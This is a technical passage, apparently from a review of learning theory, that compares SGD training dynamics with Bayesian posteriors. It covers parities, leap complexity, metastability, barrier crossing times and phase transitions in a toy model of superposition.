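Removing the gradient noise would not make the 100-bit parity easy to learn. For the same single hidden unit with 2,000 training examples, even the full-batch gradient differs from the average over all possible inputs by about 0.016 per weight, over a thousand times the signal. This error recurs at every step, so training would probably fit the examples through accidental correlations. With that many examples, the posterior could already lie almost entirely on the parity, which is the kind of mismatch that counts against the equilibrium account. But the failure need not be permanent. On small parities with limited data, Barak and colleagues saw networks memorise the training set first and find the parity much later.

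The exact average gradient contains the answer. Barak and colleagues prove that, for certain starting weights, a single gradient step on a batch of about N^k examples identifies the relevant bits. The gap between SGD and the posterior on parities therefore arises because the gradient's signal is so weak that almost any noise or other error hides it.

Barzilai and Shamir prove a version of this for plain SGD with its actual sampling noise. When the average gradient is tiny, the first-layer weights move almost like a random walk, which in N dimensions has an alignment of only about 1/√N with any particular direction. Barzilai and Shamir apply this result to the target sin(u·x), a continuous relative of parity, where x is Gaussian and the unknown vector u has length √N. For large enough N, a two-layer network of width at most polynomial in N makes almost no progress in exp(N^(1/3)) steps, even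 if its hidden units compute sines. The theorem assumes small steps, one new example per step and a loss based on correlation.

### Pseudorandom functions

Efficient algorithms can learn parities from noiseless labels, but if modern cryptography is sound, they cannot learn pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key to produce a bit. Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips.

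Suppose SGD could learn to predict the pseudorandom function's outputs for new inputs with 60% accuracy in a feasible number of steps. One could then train a network on outputs from an unknown source and test it on new inputs. Accuracy near 60% would indicate that the source is the pseudorandom function, and accuracy near 50% would indicate that it is coin flips. This test would break the cryptography, so SGD can't feasibly learn the function.

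One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is an unproven but standard assumption, which Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) call mild in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every function that is efficient to compute.

Bayesian inference has no such limit. If the key has 128 bits, a learner that knows everything but the key needs only slightly more than 128 examples. A Bayesian neural network must also learn the circuit that computes the function. If the weights that implement this circuit have a prior probability of 2^(−1,000,000), the network needs about a million examples. After that, the posterior predicts new outputs almost perfectly, while every feasible learner still performs at about chance level.

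The same argument rules out any efficient method for sampling this posterior, so the weakness is not specific to SGD. But the argument also means the posterior cannot predict the outcome of practical training for every task.

### Leap complexity

Two other targets show how the path of training can determine what SGD learns:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The learner does not know which of 100 input bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The target x₁x₂x₃ has 161,700 possibilities, and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has 970,200 because the order of the bits matters. Yet SGD learns the second target much faster. Its first term makes x₁ correlate with the label, so the weights on x₁ grow early. Once the hidden units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong gradient for x₂, and the last term then produces one for x₃. When x₁x₂x₃ is the whole target, SGD has to find all three bits together, and the initial gradients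 for the relevant weights are only of order 1/N.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity called the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products, the leap L is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD needs about N^(L−1) steps, or N if L = 1, ignoring logarithms and constants. The total computing time for a network of fixed width and depth would then be about N^L, or N² if L = 1.

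| Target, with 100 input bits | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |

The conjecture assumes independent inputs that are either random signs or Gaussian, and a target whose number of relevant variables stays fixed as N grows. The network must be fully connected, with random starting weights that favour no direction, and must see a new example at every step. The conjecture excludes a negligible set of coefficients. The proof covers a narrower case, in which a two-layer network learns certain nested products of Gaussian inputs by training one layer at a time, with limits on the size of the weights.

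In an experiment without these modifications, a network with 100 inputs learned the sum of x₁, x₁⋯x₅, x₁⋯x₉ and x₁⋯x₁₄. The loss fell in stages as the network learned each term in turn. The first term took about N steps, the next two about N³ each, and the last about N⁴.

If the target were only x₁ + x₁⋯x₁₄, the leap would be 13. SGD should then learn x₁ quickly but need about 10²⁴ further steps to learn the rest, although an ideal learner given the target's form could almost certainly identify it from 60 examples. Any realistic run would end with the function x₁, which is metastable here because SGD stays with it long after the posterior has concentrated on the full target. Including the intermediate terms x₁⋯x₅ and x₁⋯x₉ would let SGD progress beyond x₁. These terms would also give a Bayesian learner more evidence about which bits matter, but it doesn't need them as intermediate steps.

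### Reused examples

Practical training usually uses each example many times, which can make some targets much easier to learn. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x and u is an unknown unit vector. The average of yz is zero, so the label has no linear correlation with z. When SGD takes a step on an example, the weights change by an amount that depends on y. If SGD then uses the same example again, the new gradient contains higher powers of y, including y³, which is correlated with z because the average of y³z is 324.

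*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) uses this effect to prove that about N examples are enough to learn polynomial targets that depend on one direction. Learning the target above in one pass would take about N² examples. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) independently reached a similar result. The first proof relies on a special schedule for reusing batches, but *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) finds a comparable advantage for SGD that passes through the data repeatedly.

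Taking powers of the label does not help enough when the target is an even function of z, such as z². *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that full-batch training can still gain a little in such cases. For a truncated version of z², it needs about N examples instead of N log N, but this advantage disappears in the same setting without the truncation.

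For parity, the label is always +1 or −1, so y³ = y and reusing data adds no new correlations. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found that reusing a small data set speeds up parity learning. With 20 input bits and six relevant ones, full-batch training on 16,384 examples took 1,500 steps, compared with over 2,000 when every batch contained all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step also needed much less computation, so the smaller data set reduced the total by about 99%.

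Both runs used full batches, so lower gradient noise can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to chance imbalances in the small data set, which make the output layer grow faster and so strengthen the gradients in the first layer. Training on a small data set with random labels gave a similar speedup, and adjusting the initial scale or learning rate of each layer removed much of the difference. Reusing data therefore corrects a poor balance between layers here, but the results do not show that it changes how the computation needed grows with N and k.

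### Curricula and correlated data

Changing the inputs can help much more. If each bit is −1 only 10% of the time, its average is 0.8. For the six-bit parity, the average product of the label and a relevant bit is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while for an irrelevant bit it is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. About a thousand examples would be enough to detect the difference.

A curriculum can therefore begin with inputs that contain few −1s and move on to uniform ones. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reviews proofs that this reduces the time and the number of examples that SGD needs. An exact posterior depends on which examples the learner has seen but not on their order, so it would be the same if the uniform inputs came first.

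Other curricula supply intermediate answers. In the task used by *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one intermediate bit reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trains a model to write out all the intermediate steps of a parity, then removes them one at a time. The aim is for the model to eventually give the answer directly.

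Even with uniformly distributed inputs, learning becomes easier if successive inputs are related. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that when the inputs come from a random walk, a two-layer network can learn any parity with a fixed number of relevant bits in a number of steps proportional to N. Successive inputs differ in few bits, so a change in the label is evidence that one of those bits matters.

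These benefits may not carry over to ordinary training. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) notes that curricula often help little in supervised learning but can be highly effective in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In the paper's simplified model, learning without a curriculum can be exponentially slow if rewards are rare.

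### Networks built to simulate other algorithms

SGD can learn noise-free parities with some networks, so no lower bound for this task can cover every network. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The starting weights do not depend on the particular function, but they are carefully constructed so that the training steps carry out the other algorithm's computation. For parities, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

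In the paper by Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, what SGD can learn depends on the precision of the gradient relative to the batch size. Changing one example in a batch of m changes the average gradient by about 1/m. If the rounding error ρ is much smaller than that, the gradient contains information about individual examples, and a suitable network can extract it. With ρ = 0.001, SGD can simulate any efficient learner if the batch has fewer than 125 examples, but for 100-bit inputs and batches much larger than about five million, it can do no more than a statistical-query learner. Full-batch training can also simulate any efficient learner if ρ is below 1/(8n), where n is the size of the training set, so random batches are not required.

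Barzilai and Shamir describe the construction as extremely unnatural. Their own lower bound does not cover it, because the gradients of some of its units vanish during training. The universality results show what SGD could do with a specially designed network, but they give no reason to expect a randomly initialised network to learn the 100-bit parity. The cryptographic argument also still holds, because it concerns tasks that have no efficient algorithm for SGD to simulate.

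### Are natural tasks like this?

Parities and pseudorandom functions are extreme cases, because a partly correct answer gives no advantage over guessing. Natural data may be more like the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where simple patterns help a network find more complicated ones. In the odd-or-even digit task, for instance, individual pixels already correlate with the label, so gradient descent has a useful signal from the start. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the posterior on that task is therefore little evidence about tasks without such a signal.

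Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent real tasks, such as those in natural language and programming, contain subtasks that resemble parity. If real tasks do contain such subtasks, a network could perform well overall and still miss a rule that its training data fully determine. We could not predict this failure from the posterior, because it does not measure how hard a solution is to find.

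## Quasi-static learning: what it assumes and when it breaks down

The posterior can favour a solution that SGD would need an enormous number of steps to find, so using the posterior to describe training requires an assumption about time. The usual assumption is that training is quasi-static, a term from thermodynamics for a process slow enough that the system stays in equilibrium with its surroundings. Each training run would then pass through a series of equilibria, all of which could be described by calculations about the posterior.

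Let κ be a control quantity, such as the temperature, and let p_κ be the equilibrium distribution over weights when κ is fixed. Training is quasi-static if, at every moment, the weights of many independent runs approximately follow p_κ for the current value of κ. The relaxation time is how long the weights take to approach the new equilibrium after a small change in κ. For training to be quasi-static, κ must therefore change very little within one relaxation time.

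Suppose a valley has loss (w − f)² and its floor f moves at a speed of 0.001 per unit of time. (Each SGD step counts as time η, as before.) Gradient flow trails the floor by a constant 0.0005, where the slope is just steep enough to move the weight at the same speed. In a quartic valley, with loss (w − f)⁴, the lag is 0.063, more than a hundred times larger.

*A Free-Energy Principle for Representation Learning* (2020) derives training rules that adjust the weights whenever the control quantities change, to keep them at equilibrium. Ordinary SGD makes no such adjustment, so its weights stay near equilibrium only if they relax fast enough.

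### Examples, temperature or time?

In Bayesian learning, the control quantity is the number of examples, n. An experimenter could imitate Bayesian learning by adding examples slowly and letting the weights settle after each one, but training on a fixed data set keeps n constant.

When training uses each example only once, the number of examples seen grows with every step, but SGD's equilibrium does not sharpen as the Bayesian posterior does. With uniform gradient noise of variance c per example, SGD's temperature is ηc/(2m), which depends only on the current step size η and batch size m. To match the posterior for the mt examples seen after t steps, the step size would have to fall as 2/(ct). The elapsed time would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples. With c = 1, going from 1,000 examples to 1,000,000 would take about 14 time units. That is more than enough to relax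 within valley B of the two-valley loss, which takes about half a unit, but far too little to cross most barriers.

Temperature is a more practical control quantity, since reducing the step size or enlarging the batch lowers it. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method named after the slow cooling of metals, uses the same idea. It starts at a high temperature, so that the system can move between valleys, and cools gradually with the aim of ending in the best one.

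Training longer changes neither n nor the temperature, so the equilibrium stays the same and a run can only approach it. To treat time as a control quantity, one has to show that the weights at time t resemble the equilibrium for some n or temperature that depends on t.

In a single quadratic valley, training longer resembles adding data, because both fit the steep directions before the shallow ones. Suppose the curvature is h, the weight starts at zero, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. After time t, gradient flow has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−ht) of the distance to the best fit, while the posterior mean for n examples has covered nh/(1 + nh). If n = t, gradient flow has covered 9.5% and the posterior mean 9.1% when ht = 0.1, and 63% and 50% when ht = 1. The argument does not extend to the two-valley loss, where training longer never moves a noiseless run from A to B.

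A transition during training can also happen without a change of equilibrium. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) solve a model in which a random weight matrix learns to match a simple target matrix. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ε and adds ε times the target, where ε is the step size. At first, the target's contribution is too weak to stand out from the random part. At a critical time, one eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix separates from the continuous band formed by the others, and its eigenvector begins to align with the target.

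For square matrices whose initial random part has scale σ, their formulas give a critical time t that satisfies (1 − ε)^t = 1/(1 + σ). With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about step 69. But the loss has a single minimum and falls by the same 2% at every step, before and after the transition. In this example, the target's contribution becomes large enough to detect at the critical time, but runs do not move between phases.

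### Global and local equilibrium

Global equilibrium means that runs follow the posterior both within each phase and between phases. On the two-valley loss with 500 examples, about 3% of runs would be in valley A. Under the weaker condition of equilibrium within each phase, the runs in each valley would follow the posterior restricted to that valley, but the proportion of runs in each valley could be anything and might depend on how training began.

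The quasi-static explanation of abrupt changes in training has three premises:

- Within each phase, the weights relax quickly.
- The control quantity changes slowly by comparison.
- Once the free energies of two phases cross, runs soon pass from the old phase to the new one.

When relaxation is fast and change is slow, training runs stay near equilibrium within their phase. They stay near global equilibrium only if they also move between phases, in which case a Bayesian phase transition would appear as a sudden change in the network.

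Relaxation is slowest in degenerate phases, which are the main subject of singular learning theory. Under Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature n, the relaxation time in valley B does not depend on n, but in the quartic valley A it grows as √n, so it is ten times longer at n = 10,000 than at n = 100. Along a completely flat valley of perfect fits there is no slope, so the weights spread only by diffusion, and covering a length ℓ takes time proportional to nℓ². SGD poses a further difficulty because the local steady state it reaches may not be the posterior restricted to the phase.

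The training schedule determines whether the control quantity changes slowly enough, and slower changes make training longer. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) studies models that define probabilities through an energy function, and compares quasi-static training with an optimised schedule of limited length. In its example with a quadratic energy, the work wasted by quasi-static training approaches zero as training time goes to infinity, but the optimised schedule wastes less if training only has to come within about 10% of its target.

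Learning does not always require a quasi-static process. *Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit* (2021) concerns networks of electrical resistors whose resistances act as weights. Here "quasistatic" means that the voltages settle before the resistances change, so it describes the network's activity rather than its weights. When the resistances changed before the voltages had settled, learning was less accurate but still reduced the errors substantially.

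### How long a crossing takes

The premise about moving between phases is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose Langevin dynamics runs on the two-valley loss at inverse temperature n, so that its equilibrium is the posterior for n examples. A run leaves valley A only when a series of random kicks carries it over a barrier of height b, which takes a time of about exp(nb), ignoring prefactors.

| Barrier height b | Crossing time at n = 120 | At n = 250 | At n = 500 |
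|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 270,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.10 | 160,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.25 | 10¹³ | 10²⁷ | 10⁵⁴ |

The two free energies cross at about n = 120. Within a million time units (100 million steps at η = 0.01), a run can follow the transition at that n only if b is below about 0.115.

A run that has not crossed to valley B by the transition becomes less likely to do so as n rises. With b = 0.1, the crossing takes 160,000 time units at n = 120, when the valleys are equally probable. At n = 250, valley B holds 75% of the posterior, but the crossing takes 400,000 times as long. More data increase B's posterior probability but also make the barrier harder to cross. In contrast, heating water further past its boiling point shortens the delay before it boils, because the added heat makes it easier for bubbles to form.

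The prefactors depend on the shape of the landscape. *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews the standard formula for the mean crossing time, in which a flatter valley or barrier top makes the crossing slower. With several weights, a pass that is broad from side to side makes it faster. *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) extends the formula to passes with other shapes. The standard formula also fails for valley A, because its floor has no curvature, but direct integration still gives the crossing time. If the top of the barrier has curvature 0.1, the prefactor at n = 120 is about 50. Including it raises the crossing time for b = 0.05 from 400 to about 20,000 and lowers the highest barrier that fits the budget from 0.115 to 0.083.

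The shape of the pass between two valleys hardly affects their free energies. The free energies therefore can't predict when a run will cross, even if they correctly predict where it would eventually go.

Large systems make the problem worse. In the hundred-weight version of the two-valley loss, the posterior moves sharply from A to B. If the barrier is also a hundred times higher, 5 instead of 0.05, the crossing time at the transition is about 10²⁶⁵. A Bayesian transition can therefore be sharp even though no training run would ever complete it. But the barrier need not grow with the whole network. If a few weights can change first and the others then follow downhill, the barrier's height depends only on those few.

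### Crossing times for SGD

*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar law for SGD itself, with finite steps. The average number of steps before SGD reaches the lowest minimum grows as exp(E/η), where η is the step size and E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, climbing a height b adds 2b/σ² to E, and moving downhill adds nothing. Halving the step size therefore roughly squares the time to cross a barrier.

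They tested the law on a function of two variables with three minima, running SGD 500 times at each step size η. Each run started near the middle minimum and had to reach the lowest one, on one side. Some runs went there directly, but others first fell into the minimum on the other side, which was deeper than the middle one, and took much longer. As predicted, the average time grew exponentially with 1/η, so smaller steps made it much longer, and the climb out of that deeper minimum determined the exponent. A typical run may therefore find the best solution quickly even when the average time is enormous, but global equilibrium also requires the trapped runs to escape.

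The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction at every setting of the weights. This assumption fails when the network fits the training data perfectly, because the gradient noise vanishes there, which can trap a run permanently.

### Annealing and freezing

The exponential crossing time also limits annealing. Crossing a barrier of height b at temperature T takes about exp(b/T), so the temperature at time t must stay above b/log t for crossings to remain possible. For b = 0.1, a run could cool to T = 1/120 after about 160,000 time units, but reaching T = 1/1,000 would take about 10⁴³. Any practical schedule cools faster than b/log t.

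Fast cooling freezes the split between phases. Suppose b = 0.25 and each run spends about a million time units at each temperature. Runs stop crossing between the valleys when the inverse temperature reaches about 55. Valley A holds 62% of the equilibrium distribution at that point, so 62% of the runs stay there however far they cool afterwards. At an inverse temperature of 1,000, valley A's equilibrium share would be 0.03%.

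The way frozen runs split between the valleys could still look Bayesian. A tempered posterior with inverse temperature 55 would predict that split correctly, but it would overestimate the spread of the weights within each valley, because the runs continue to relax there. A test of an equilibrium account should therefore check whether the same temperature explains both the split and the spread.

The barrier may also change during training. *An Eyring-Kramers law for slowly oscillating bistable diffusions* (2020) calculates crossing times when a barrier rises and falls periodically. Most crossings happen close to when the barrier is lowest. The ordinary formula applies at each moment, as though the barrier were fixed, only if the oscillation is slow enough. If the same holds in training, a sudden change would occur when the barrier is low, which might be long after the free energies cross.

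### Metastability and hysteresis

A run that stays in valley A after B has become more probable is metastable. It may look stable in every measurement over a realistic time, even though valley A has little posterior mass. Metastability produces hysteresis, in which the state depends on whether the control quantity rose or fell to its present value.

On the two-valley loss, valley A never loses stability, because its floor is a minimum for every n. In other models, the old phase eventually stops being a minimum, at a point physicists call the spinodal, and even a noiseless run then has to leave it.

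Weight decay gives an example. A network with three layers of one weight each multiplies its input by u₁u₂u₃, and the target is to multiply by 1:

L = (u₁u₂u₃ − 1)²/2 + γ(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)/2

The control parameter is the weight decay strength, γ. At low temperature, the phase with the lower L has the lower free energy. For small γ, the best weights have a product near 1. This product falls as γ increases, and at γ = 0.397, where it reaches 1/2, setting all the weights to zero gives an equally low L. Beyond this point, the zero solution has the lower L, but the useful, nonzero solution remains a local minimum until γ = 0.472, where the product of its weights is 1/4.

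If γ rises slowly, a noiseless run stays at the useful solution past 0.397 and drops to zero at 0.472. If γ then falls again, the run stays at zero for every positive γ, because weight decay makes zero a minimum. The equilibrium would switch between the two solutions at 0.397 whether γ was rising or falling. Changing γ more slowly would not make a noiseless run follow the equilibrium, but adding noise would let the run switch earlier.

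Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, describe transitions of this kind in networks with nonlinear activations, and report hysteresis when they vary the regularisation. Following earlier work by Ziyin and Ueda, they state in the main text that the transition to the zero solution is continuous with one hidden layer and abrupt with more. The abstract mistakenly swaps the two cases. Transitions can also occur between two useful solutions. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports five such transitions in a digit classifier as weight decay changes. At each one, the network gains or loses its accuracy on particular digits.

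### Continuous transitions

With only two weights, the same calculation gives a continuous transition. The best product is 1 − γ for γ below 1 and zero above it, and no barrier separates the two solutions because they merge at γ = 1.

However, the loss becomes very flat near the transition. For γ slightly below 1, the relaxation time is 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 time units at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999. No matter how slowly γ rises, the run must fall behind before the transition. If γ rises by 0.0001 per time unit, this happens about 0.007 before γ reaches 1, when the relaxation time equals the time left before the transition.

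Changing γ a hundred times more slowly shrinks the interval in which the run falls behind to a tenth of its width. Running the two-valley case a hundred times longer at n = 120 raises the highest barrier it can cross by only 0.04. Quasi-static descriptions therefore work much better for continuous transitions, although they still fail in a short interval close to the critical point.

### Leaving a saddle point

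Training can also change suddenly without any phase transition in the posterior. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. A run that starts near a saddle point moves away slowly at first and then exponentially faster, without crossing a barrier.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, show how this produces a series of plateaus. Suppose a network multiplies one input by u₁v₁ and another, uncorrelated with it, by u₂v₂. The targets are 3 and 1, so the loss is

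L = (u₁v₁ − 3)²/2 + (u₂v₂ − 1)²/2

If a pair of weights starts equal and positive, its product a obeys da/dt = 2a(s − a) under gradient flow, where s is the target. When all four weights start at 0.01, the first product reaches half its target at t = 1.7 and the second at t = 4.6. The loss drops from 5, plateaus at about 0.5, and then drops to zero. During the plateau, the weights are near the saddle point where u₁v₁ = 3 and u₂ = v₂ = 0. If the weights start at 0.0001 instead, the two drops come later, at t = 3.3 and t = 9.2, but each is as quick as before.

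*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves equations of this type for full weight matrices with suitably aligned starting weights, and finds that the network learns stronger patterns in the data earlier. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that with very small starting weights, training generally passes close to a sequence of saddle points, each with a weight matrix of higher rank than the last. It proves this for the path between the first two saddle points.

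The posterior goes through a similar sequence as examples are added. With a standard Gaussian prior and label noise of variance 100, the most probable weights reach half of the first target at n = 67 and half of the second at n = 200. The order is the same as in training, and the ratio of the two values of n (3) is close to the ratio of the two training times (2.7).

This similarity does not make training quasi-static. The data set stays the same throughout the run, and its posterior may favour fitting both targets from the start. Changing the size of the starting weights changes when the drops happen but does not affect the posterior. The plateau is not an equilibrium within a phase either, because the weights keep moving away from a saddle point in at least one direction. Finding the same sequence of solutions in training and in the posterior therefore does not show that the run stayed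 near equilibrium.

Leaving a saddle point is usually much faster than crossing a barrier, because the escape time depends only logarithmically on the starting distance from the saddle. Escape can still be very slow when the downhill slope is tiny. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄, SGD would stay at the solution x₁ for an astronomical number of steps, even with no barrier.

### Wide networks that know the true prior

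The toy models don't show which of these situations large networks are in. Barbier and colleagues have studied the question in networks large enough to have sharp transitions and simple enough for equilibrium calculations. A "teacher" network with random weights labels the data, and a "student" with the same architecture learns from them. The student's prior is the distribution that generated the teacher's weights, so its posterior gives the best possible predictions. The width of the hidden layer is proportional to the number of inputs, d, and the number of examples, n, is proportional to d², so the control parameter is α = n/d².

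In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find two phases in networks with one hidden layer. In the "universal" phase, the student learns certain combinations of the teacher's weights without learning the weights themselves. In the "specialisation" phase, the student's individual hidden units align with the teacher's, and the error is much lower. They locate the transition by comparing the free energies of the two solutions. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but its predictions match simulations closely.

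They then tested whether algorithms starting from random weights reach the specialised solution once it has the lower free energy. For teachers with hidden weights of +1 or −1, a standard Monte Carlo sampler got stuck. Samplers started at the teacher's own weights did find the specialised solution.

With Gaussian hidden weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam could reach the specialised phase, but a follow-up paper, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), reports that the time they needed grew exponentially with d when the output weights took only a few distinct values. Both algorithms quickly reached a plateau and left it very slowly. With enough data, the equilibrium moves to the specialised phase, but large networks would remain in the universal phase for any practical training time. Global equilibrium therefore fails here even for Hamiltonian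 Monte Carlo, which is designed to sample the posterior.

The difficulty depends on the target. If the teacher's output weights are Gaussian, its hidden units differ continuously in importance, and the more important ones specialise with less data, so the single transition becomes a long series of smaller ones. In this case, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence of exponential slowing, although they call the tests inconclusive. Smaller transitions may have lower barriers, which would explain an absence of exponential slowing, much as the intermediate terms of a staircase function help SGD.

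### Is the plateau an equilibrium?

Equilibrium theory predicts the error on the plateau quite well, although it fails to predict which phase the algorithms reach. Beyond the transition, the equations for the equilibrium error also have a metastable solution, the universal one, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed at the error of that solution.

The prediction for Adam has an extra factor of 2. Averaging the outputs of many posterior samples gives an error ε. A single sample has an error of 2ε, because the teacher is distributed like another posterior sample, and the expected squared difference between two independent samples is twice their variance. If the hidden units use the activation max(0, x), Adam's error plateaus at 2ε, which matches a single sample from the metastable state.

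A wider student does better. The average of s samples should have an error of (1 + 1/s)ε, or 1.2ε for five samples. When the teacher had 100 hidden units, a student with 500 trained by Adam reached about this error, as if it contained five independent samples. The extra width lowered the error, but the student still did not reach the specialised solution in a practical time.

These results are good evidence for a weaker quasi-static account, in which training stays near equilibrium within a phase that is no longer the most probable, but they concern only the error. With a tanh activation, Adam's plateau was near ε instead of 2ε, so a single trained network did about as well as the average of many posterior samples and can't have been a typical sample. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the unspecialised tanh network behaves like a linear model, for which optimisers can match the Bayesian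 average. In that case, the posterior predicts the phase and the best error within it, but not the distribution of trained weights.

The theory does not describe the path of training. The experiments show that runs can get stuck in a metastable phase, but each run used a fixed data set, so none of them tracked a single network while the amount of data slowly increased.

Dynamical mean-field theory offers a stricter test of whether a plateau is an equilibrium. Without assuming equilibrium, it calculates how strongly a large network's state at one time in training correlates with its state at a later time, and how much a small push at the earlier time changes the later state. In Langevin training at equilibrium, both quantities depend only on the time between the two states, and the response to the push equals the rate at which the correlation decays, divided by the temperature. If the correlation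 decays more slowly the longer training has lasted, the weights are still moving away from where they started, even if the loss has stopped falling.

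## Phase transitions in the posterior and in training: a toy model and small transformers

Comparing sudden changes in training with phase transitions in the posterior requires a network that shows both and is small enough to sample reliably. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies such a network with only 18 weights.

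### A network whose solutions are polygons

The network has to copy six input features to its output through a hidden layer of only two units. Each feature i therefore has an arrow W_i in the plane, and each output also has a bias b_i. Only one feature is active in each example, with a strength x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When feature i is active, output j is

max(0, (W_i·W_j)x + b_j)

Output i should equal x and the other five should be 0. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the six outputs.

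Six arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so features interfere. A negative bias suppresses the interference but also weakens the correct output. In one solution, the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, each with length 1.32 and a bias of −0.62. When a feature is active at full strength, its own output is 1.13 and its two neighbours' outputs are 0.25. The neighbours' outputs are zero when the feature's strength is below 0.71, but the feature's own output is also zero below 0.35.

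The 5-gon represents five features by the corners of a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, whose output is always 0. The missing feature accounts for 0.0556 of the total loss of 0.0687. In a variant, the 5⁺-gon, the sixth output has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs that feature's average value. Chen and colleagues prove that all three are critical points of the expected loss, where the gradient is zero. There are also several 4-gons, some with one or more "dead" corners, whose bias is so negative that the output is always 0.

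For both the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves upward. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, which leaves the 6-gon with 17 such directions and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its bias don't affect the output either. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ = 7.

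### From five corners to six

The free energy of each phase is approximately nL + λ log n + c. Chen and colleagues calculate c from the prior alone. For a standard Gaussian prior, c is half the squared length of the weight vector, plus a term that all phases share.

| Solution | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ | Prior term c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62417 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.62764 |
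| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.37767 |

Subtracting the 5-gon's free energy from the 6-gon's gives

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535

This is zero at n = 601, the predicted critical sample size. Without the prior term, the predicted critical sample size would be about 445. The formula gives the 5-gon about six times the posterior mass of the 6-gon at n = 500, and the 6-gon about six times the posterior mass of the 5-gon at n = 700.

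To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For each sample size, they ran six chains from random starting points on each of ten data sets. They classified every posterior sample by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases. The most common phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. In a version with five features, the posterior moved similarly from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. Below about 400 examples, many samples were not close to any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison in that range.

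This is one of the clearest confirmations of Watanabe's formula at a modest sample size. The exact match at 601 is partly luck, because the constant leaves out the curvature of the loss around each polygon and the size of the regions where weights can vary freely. Near the crossing, an error of 1 in the constant would move the prediction by about 55 examples.

The likelihood printed in the paper contains a factor of 1/2 that is missing from the loss in the table. Including this factor halves the loss difference and moves the predicted crossing to about 1,317, well past the observed one. Either the sampler did not use the factor, or the neglected constants happened to compensate for it.

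The sampler failed with larger data sets. At n = 4,000, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left, and only one of them reached the 6-gon, so the proportion of 6-gon samples depended mainly on where the chains had started.

### What SGD did

For the first set of training runs, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and started SGD at a 4-gon with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to its weights. They used batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005 for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. For the second set, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior for n = 100 and again trained on 1,000 examples.

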